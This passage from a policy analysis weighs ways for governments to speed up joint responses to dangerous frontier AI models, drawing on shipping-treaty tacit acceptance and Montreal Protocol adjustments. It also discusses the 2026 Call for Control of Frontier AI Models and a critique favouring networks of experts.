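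Governments can restore some of the checks without losing much speed. An institute that reports a trigger as met could publish any staff dissent alongside the result. Reviewers it doesn't usually work with could start the same day, while the first measures are already in force, and a restriction could lapse after 60 days unless they confirm the finding. This would work for a delay to a closed model, which a government can lift in a day, but not for a public warning that names a flaw in widely used software, because nobody can take that back.

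## Giving shared bodies limited powers

Even with good plans, governments will duplicate a lot of work if each tests a model and chooses a measure on its own. They could save time by giving a shared body one limited task, such as running the first test or updating a technical rule, and keeping all other decisions for themselves. The table lists five ways to do this, starting with the one that transfers the least authority.

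| Mechanism | What governments hand over | Stage it shortens | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating committee | Nothing | Telling | The bodies that take part |
| Lead institute for each model or risk | The job of testing first | Noticing | The institutes |
| Mutual recognition of evaluations | The judgement that a test is sound | Deciding | Each government, and sometimes its parliament |
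| Cross-border response team | Staff and data, for the length of a crisis | Noticing and deciding | Network members, plus the company that holds the model |
| Delegated power to update rules | The power to change technical details | Deciding and acting | Every government, once, in a treaty or law |

### A coordinating committee

In 2015 the legal scholar Gary Marchant and the ethicist Wendell Wallach proposed "governance coordinating committees" for emerging technologies, and they later developed the idea for AI and robotics. Each committee would track what agencies, companies and standards bodies are doing, point out gaps and overlaps, and bring the right people together, but it wouldn't regulate anyone.

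In an emergency, such a committee's most useful resource would probably be an up-to-date list of which officials handle which issues. An institute with an alarming result could make one call to the committee instead of working out who deals with bank software in nine other countries. The committee could also combine partial reports and recognise when several authorities had each heard about the same incident.

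A few governments could set up a committee within months, since it needs only an office and some willing participants. But it would have only the information others chose to send it. Some agencies have to keep company reports confidential, and busy officials may stop answering a committee with no authority over them. It would then be one more body to brief, in a field that already has a hundred or so international ones.

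### A lead institute

Suppose five powerful models come out in the same month, and each of five institutes needs two weeks to test one. Testing all five in turn would take each institute ten weeks, but if each tests a different model and shares the result, they will all have the full set in two weeks.

Dividing the work among the institutes by type of risk seems safer than dividing it by where the developer is based, and the International Network did something similar in its third joint test. If they divided it by location, the American institute would lead on most closed frontier models, which makes sense given its access to them, but the others would depend on a government that keeps its main test of hacking ability secret. Dividing by risk requires no treaty, because an institute can let another go first without giving up the right to test later. The main drawback is that each institute's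 staff get less practice in the subjects it leaves to others.

EU data protection law shows how a lead authority can become a bottleneck. A company operating across the EU deals mainly with the regulator in the country where it has its main European base, which for many large American technology companies is Ireland. Regulators elsewhere complained for years that Irish decisions came too slowly, but they had only limited powers to act sooner themselves. AI institutes could guard against this by having a named deputy take over if the lead institute hasn't reported within 14 days. The deputy should also repeat any test that is likely to lead to a restriction, in case the lead has made a mistake.

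### Accepting each other's evaluations

Shipping offers a precedent for mutual recognition. Some shipping treaties require a vessel to carry a certificate showing that it has passed an inspection. Port officials in other countries normally accept the certificate, according to *Conventions*, a guide from the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping. But they can stop the ship from sailing if they have "clear grounds" for believing that its condition doesn't match its papers.

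A regulator could treat a foreign institute's evaluation the same way and accept it unless there was a specific reason for doubt. That would save the week or two that a second test takes. Governments without an institute would gain more, because they can't run a test at all. Some countries might first have to change their laws to let regulators base decisions on foreign evidence.

Recognizing other bodies' certificates works badly if some certificates are poor. A 1978 treaty set standards for training and certifying ships' crews, but the IMO could not vet how each country applied them until amendments took effect in February 1997. AI institutes would need outside checks from the start, because developers would otherwise look for the most lenient institute. Officials who read an AI evaluation also lack visible evidence comparable to the rust a port official can see on a hull.

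Governments could limit the danger by recognising alarms more readily than clearances, because accepting a mistaken alarm would probably delay a harmless model only briefly, while accepting a mistaken clearance may let a dangerous one through. Any clearance should also specify the model version and the safeguards in place, and lapse when either changes.

### A cross-border response team

Chatham House proposes teams of technical experts from several countries for AI crises, much as the World Health Organization brings doctors together during an outbreak. The teams would give advice, help diagnose the threat and help stop it from getting worse. The think tank considers the International Network the most viable host for them, because its members already test models together and several have agreements with developers. Governments would first have to expand the Network's mandate beyond measurement.

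A standing team could shorten two stages. Its members would have agreed on their methods beforehand, so they could start testing on the first day. Because officials from several governments would hear the same findings at the same time, those officials could skip the argument about whose test to believe.

Lending experts would strain institutes that have few of them. The experts would also need security clearance from more than one government, which can take months, so they would have to get it before a crisis. Chatham House suggests building on groups whose members already trust each other, such as the EU, the G7 or the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, though a Five Eyes team would leave out most of the Network's members.

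Like the African standby forces, the team might never be used as intended, especially if each call-out needed ten separate approvals. It might also struggle to get access to models, since testing a closed American one would require permission from the company and perhaps from the US government.

### How the shipping agency made silence count as consent

Test methods and reporting rules for AI go out of date within months, and governments can rarely renegotiate them that quickly. Shipping regulators had a slower version of this problem in the 1960s. The 1960 version of SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, entered into force in 1965. Governments adopted six sets of amendments to it between 1966 and 1973, but none took effect.

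Each amendment needed formal acceptance by two-thirds of the member states. As more states joined, an amendment came to need more acceptances than the treaty had needed to take effect. Most governments probably had no strong objection to the amendments but never got round to the paperwork. In 1974 governments had to adopt a new treaty to bring in the changes.

The new treaty used a procedure called tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough states object. For most of the technical annexes of the 1974 treaty, it works like this:

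1. Governments adopt an amendment, and IMO sends it to every member state.
2. A waiting period begins, normally two years. IMO's safety committee can shorten it, but not to less than one year.
3. The amendment fails if more than a third of the member states object, or if the objectors own at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage.
4. Otherwise, all the states count as having accepted it.

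Suppose a treaty has 90 members, of which 40 accept an amendment, 10 object and 40 never reply. Under the old rule the amendment fails, because it needs 60 acceptances. Under tacit acceptance, members that don't reply count as accepting, and it would take 31 objections to block the amendment, so it passes unless the ten objectors own half the ships.

The International Maritime Organization reports that amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months. Some shipping treaties allow less time. *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* reproduces a clause under which changes to an annex take effect after 15 months unless a third of the governments refuse within the first 12. Governments that refuse aren't bound, so the changes take effect sooner but don't apply everywhere.

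### Where tacit acceptance didn't help

Silence counts as consent only after governments have adopted an amendment, which they may never do. In April 2025, the IMO approved a draft Net-Zero Framework, which combined a fuel standard for ships with a price on their emissions. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that a group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked the framework's formal launch that October, and that members postponed adoption for a year. On 4 December 2026, 20 months after the approval, another meeting ended without adopting it.

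Members have instead agreed on the outline of a different text, which they plan to negotiate in April 2027. Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, explains that under this outline the rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than first planned. IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote, arguing that a split could make it harder to write the guidelines and set up the checks the rules would need. His argument has some merit, since member states do all the enforcing and IMO has no power to make them.

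The dispute was partly about what the fast procedure was for. According to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026), several delegations argued that compulsory payments didn't belong in the treaty's air-pollution annex. Governments accept silent consent for rules on lifeboats and fire doors, but are much less willing to accept it when large sums of money are involved. An AI body should expect the same reaction if it tried to restrict a model using a procedure meant for test methods.

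### Adjustments to the ozone treaty

Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) goes further than tacit acceptance, because it lets members tighten some of the treaty's limits by a vote that binds every member, including those that voted against the change. Members receive a proposed "adjustment" at least six months before the meeting. They try to reach consensus, and if they can't, a two-thirds majority is enough, as long as it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The adjustment takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary (the UN secretary-general) formally notifies the members, and no parliament has to ratify it.

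Three early adjustments to the Montreal Protocol became legally binding eight to ten months after the parties agreed to them, judging by the dates in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* and the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Six months of that was the fixed waiting period, and the rest was the time it took to send out the notice.

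| Change | Agreed | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendments to the 1960 ship safety treaty, by formal acceptance | 1966–1973 | Never | – |
| Shipping amendments, by tacit acceptance | Various | Various | Usually 18–24 months |
| London adjustments | 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | 8 months |
| Copenhagen adjustments | 25 November 1992 | 22 September 1993 | 10 months |
| Vienna adjustments | 7 December 1995 | 5 August 1996 | 8 months |
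| Kigali Amendment to the ozone treaty, by ratification | 15 October 2016 | 1 January 2019 | 26 months |

In 1987 industrial countries promised only to halve their use of CFCs, the best-known ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. Through the London and Copenhagen adjustments, they committed to ending almost all use from January 1996. Members have kept using the adjustment procedure, most recently in 2018, and UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists the results by meeting.

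However, an adjustment can only change the limits on substances that the treaty already covers. To add a new substance, members have to amend the treaty, and each country then decides whether to ratify the amendment. Hydrofluorocarbons weren't on the list, so governments needed the Kigali Amendment to limit them. Similarly, an AI agreement with a fixed list of dangerous abilities wouldn't cover the first unexpected one, when a fast response matters most.

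### What an AI version could cover

Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, written with several other research groups, found a strong case for international coordination in five areas, including model evaluations and incident monitoring. The case was weaker or mixed for data privacy, bias and the distribution of chips. The two areas named above also contain many small technical rules that need frequent changes, so they look like the best place to start. A shared body could have the power to update:

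- the standard tests for each dangerous ability, and the number of attempts and tokens a model gets
- the score at which an institute has to tell the others
- the kinds of incident that companies report, and the deadlines
- the format of reports and the list of people who receive them

A shared body could not ban a model, order a company to pay anything or decide who is liable for damage. Governments would keep those powers, partly because they would refuse to give them up and partly because the shipping talks show the risk of using a technical procedure for more than it was designed to do.

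Neither precedent is fast enough as it stands. If METR's latest trend holds, the length of tasks that models can complete will grow nearly fivefold in eight months and 32-fold in 18. But IMO's waiting periods are long because shipowners have to refit ships, and chemical companies needed time to find substitutes for CFCs. An institute can change a test's settings in a day, and a company can probably start using a new reporting form within a few weeks. With thirty days' notice before a vote and thirty days for objections, an update would take effect in about two months.

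The EU already does something like this. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if its training used more than a certain amount of computing. The Commission can change that threshold by itself, and the change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

Other governments would first have to agree to the arrangement in a treaty or in their own laws, which could take years. The International Network could start sooner with its voluntary guidance, which needs no treaty. A new test method might become the Network's common method after 30 days unless more than a third of the members (at least four of the ten) objected.

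In a binding version, it would be hard to decide how to weigh objections. Shipping agreements give extra weight to objections from the countries that own the most ships. If an AI agreement did the same with computing power, the United States could block any change alone, since it has most of the capacity in the largest AI supercomputers. The ozone treaty's rule, which requires separate majorities in two groups, wouldn't avoid this if one group consisted of the two leading AI powers, because both would have to agree. A US veto may be unavoidable anyway, because rules that the United States rejected wouldn't cover most of the leading developers.

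Giving shared bodies these powers would reduce scrutiny. Parliaments would see technical changes late or not at all, even though some, such as a low reporting threshold, can be expensive for companies. A small group of experts could also come to dominate the process. Publishing every proposal at the start of the notice period and setting an expiry date on the power would help.

### The call for a new institution

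Some governments want to go further. On 21 September 2026, Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish president Alexander Stubb published a joint appeal (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They and the other signatories want companies to test models before deployment and give qualified outsiders enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

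The appeal came together informally. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) report in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* that Støre texted Canadian prime minister Mark Carney, who agreed within ten minutes. This fits Hardt's finding that personal ties speed up decisions, although Carney was agreeing to a short statement that contained no commitments.

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries were at the launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Spain, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, a day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission, and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had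 not signed. Half of the International Network's ten members were on the original list.

The proposed institution's three powers vary widely in difficulty. Almost any organisation can convene a meeting, and an agreed threshold would at least settle when to hold one. Setting standards would need something like the procedures above. Verification is much harder, since inspectors would need access to laboratories in countries that haven't signed. Carney has separately proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. That board met repeatedly in 2026 without agreeing on a joint measure for frontier models.

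Seven weeks after the appeal, Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Declaration, whose signatories credit the Call with helping to lay the groundwork. But the text published by the Government of the Netherlands contains no plan for a new institution. Støre's government has kept working on the subject with Britain. On 12 November the two countries agreed to cooperate more closely on AI security and international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

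### Experts first, or an institution first

In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) supports the Call's demands for testing and counts more than 30 countries behind it as of October, but he doubts that a new institution is the right answer. His main worry is that too few public bodies can understand and challenge a frontier model, so governments depend on the companies they want to regulate for the evidence they need to do so. A new institution would have the same problem unless somebody trained more experts.

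Komaitis's best example is internet security. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disrupted large parts of the internet, and the response was fragmented. A coordination centre followed, but separate response teams grew up around different networks, industries and countries, and the centre did not become a world authority. In 1990 the teams formed a forum called FIRST to exchange information. Komaitis would build AI expertise in the same way, close to where people use the technology. A researcher in Nairobi may notice a language-related risk that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss. To connect these experts, he wants common standards for evaluation and reporting, trusted ways to share sensitive information, accreditation for institutes and controlled access to models.

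Supporters of the Call could answer that somebody has to write those standards, accredit the institutes and negotiate the access. If the institutes do this work by consensus, each change may take 20 months, as the Network's first guidance did. A small institution with the power to update standards would make distributed expertise work better. Komaitis's own example of ICANN supports this argument, since it is a single body that does one narrow job for the whole internet.

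They could also point out that a computer security team can usually fix the network it looks after, whereas an AI institute in Nairobi that finds a dangerous ability in an American or Chinese model has to persuade a government with power over the developer to act. More expertise in Nairobi doesn't make that government decide sooner.

Komaitis seems right to start with independent experts, because an institution without them would mostly repeat what companies told it. But his plan mainly helps people notice and report problems, and in 2026 the longest delays came in deciding what to do. The two sides are closer than the title of his article suggests, because an institution that could only update test methods and call meetings would need his network of experts and would hardly be a global overseer.

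### Which mechanism for which delay

None of the five mechanisms would have stopped Z.ai from releasing GLM-5.3 in August 2026, because only the Chinese government had authority over the company. For other delays, the table gives the mechanism that would probably work while transferring the least authority.

| Delay | How long it lasted | Lightest remedy |
|---|---|---|
| British banks had not worked out access to Claude Mythos Preview | More than 7 weeks | Coordinating committee that puts all the banks' requests to the developer together, if the developer will set places aside |
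| Other governments hear about AI incidents in California only through annual summaries | Up to a year | Coordinating committee, if California agrees to send it the reports |
| Institutes have to test several new models at once | Ten weeks instead of two, in the invented example | Lead institute for each model |
| European regulators could not test Claude Mythos Preview themselves | Weeks after AISI had published its results | Mutual recognition of AISI's evaluation |
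| Results of the third joint test followed those of the second | About 5 months | Cross-border response team with methods agreed beforehand |
| The International Network produced its first guidance on testing | 20 months | Delegated power to update test methods |
| The Financial Stability Board was still considering what it could do | 146 days | No transfer of authority; plans with triggers agreed in advance |
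| The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents | 34 months | None of the five; only the two governments could have moved faster |
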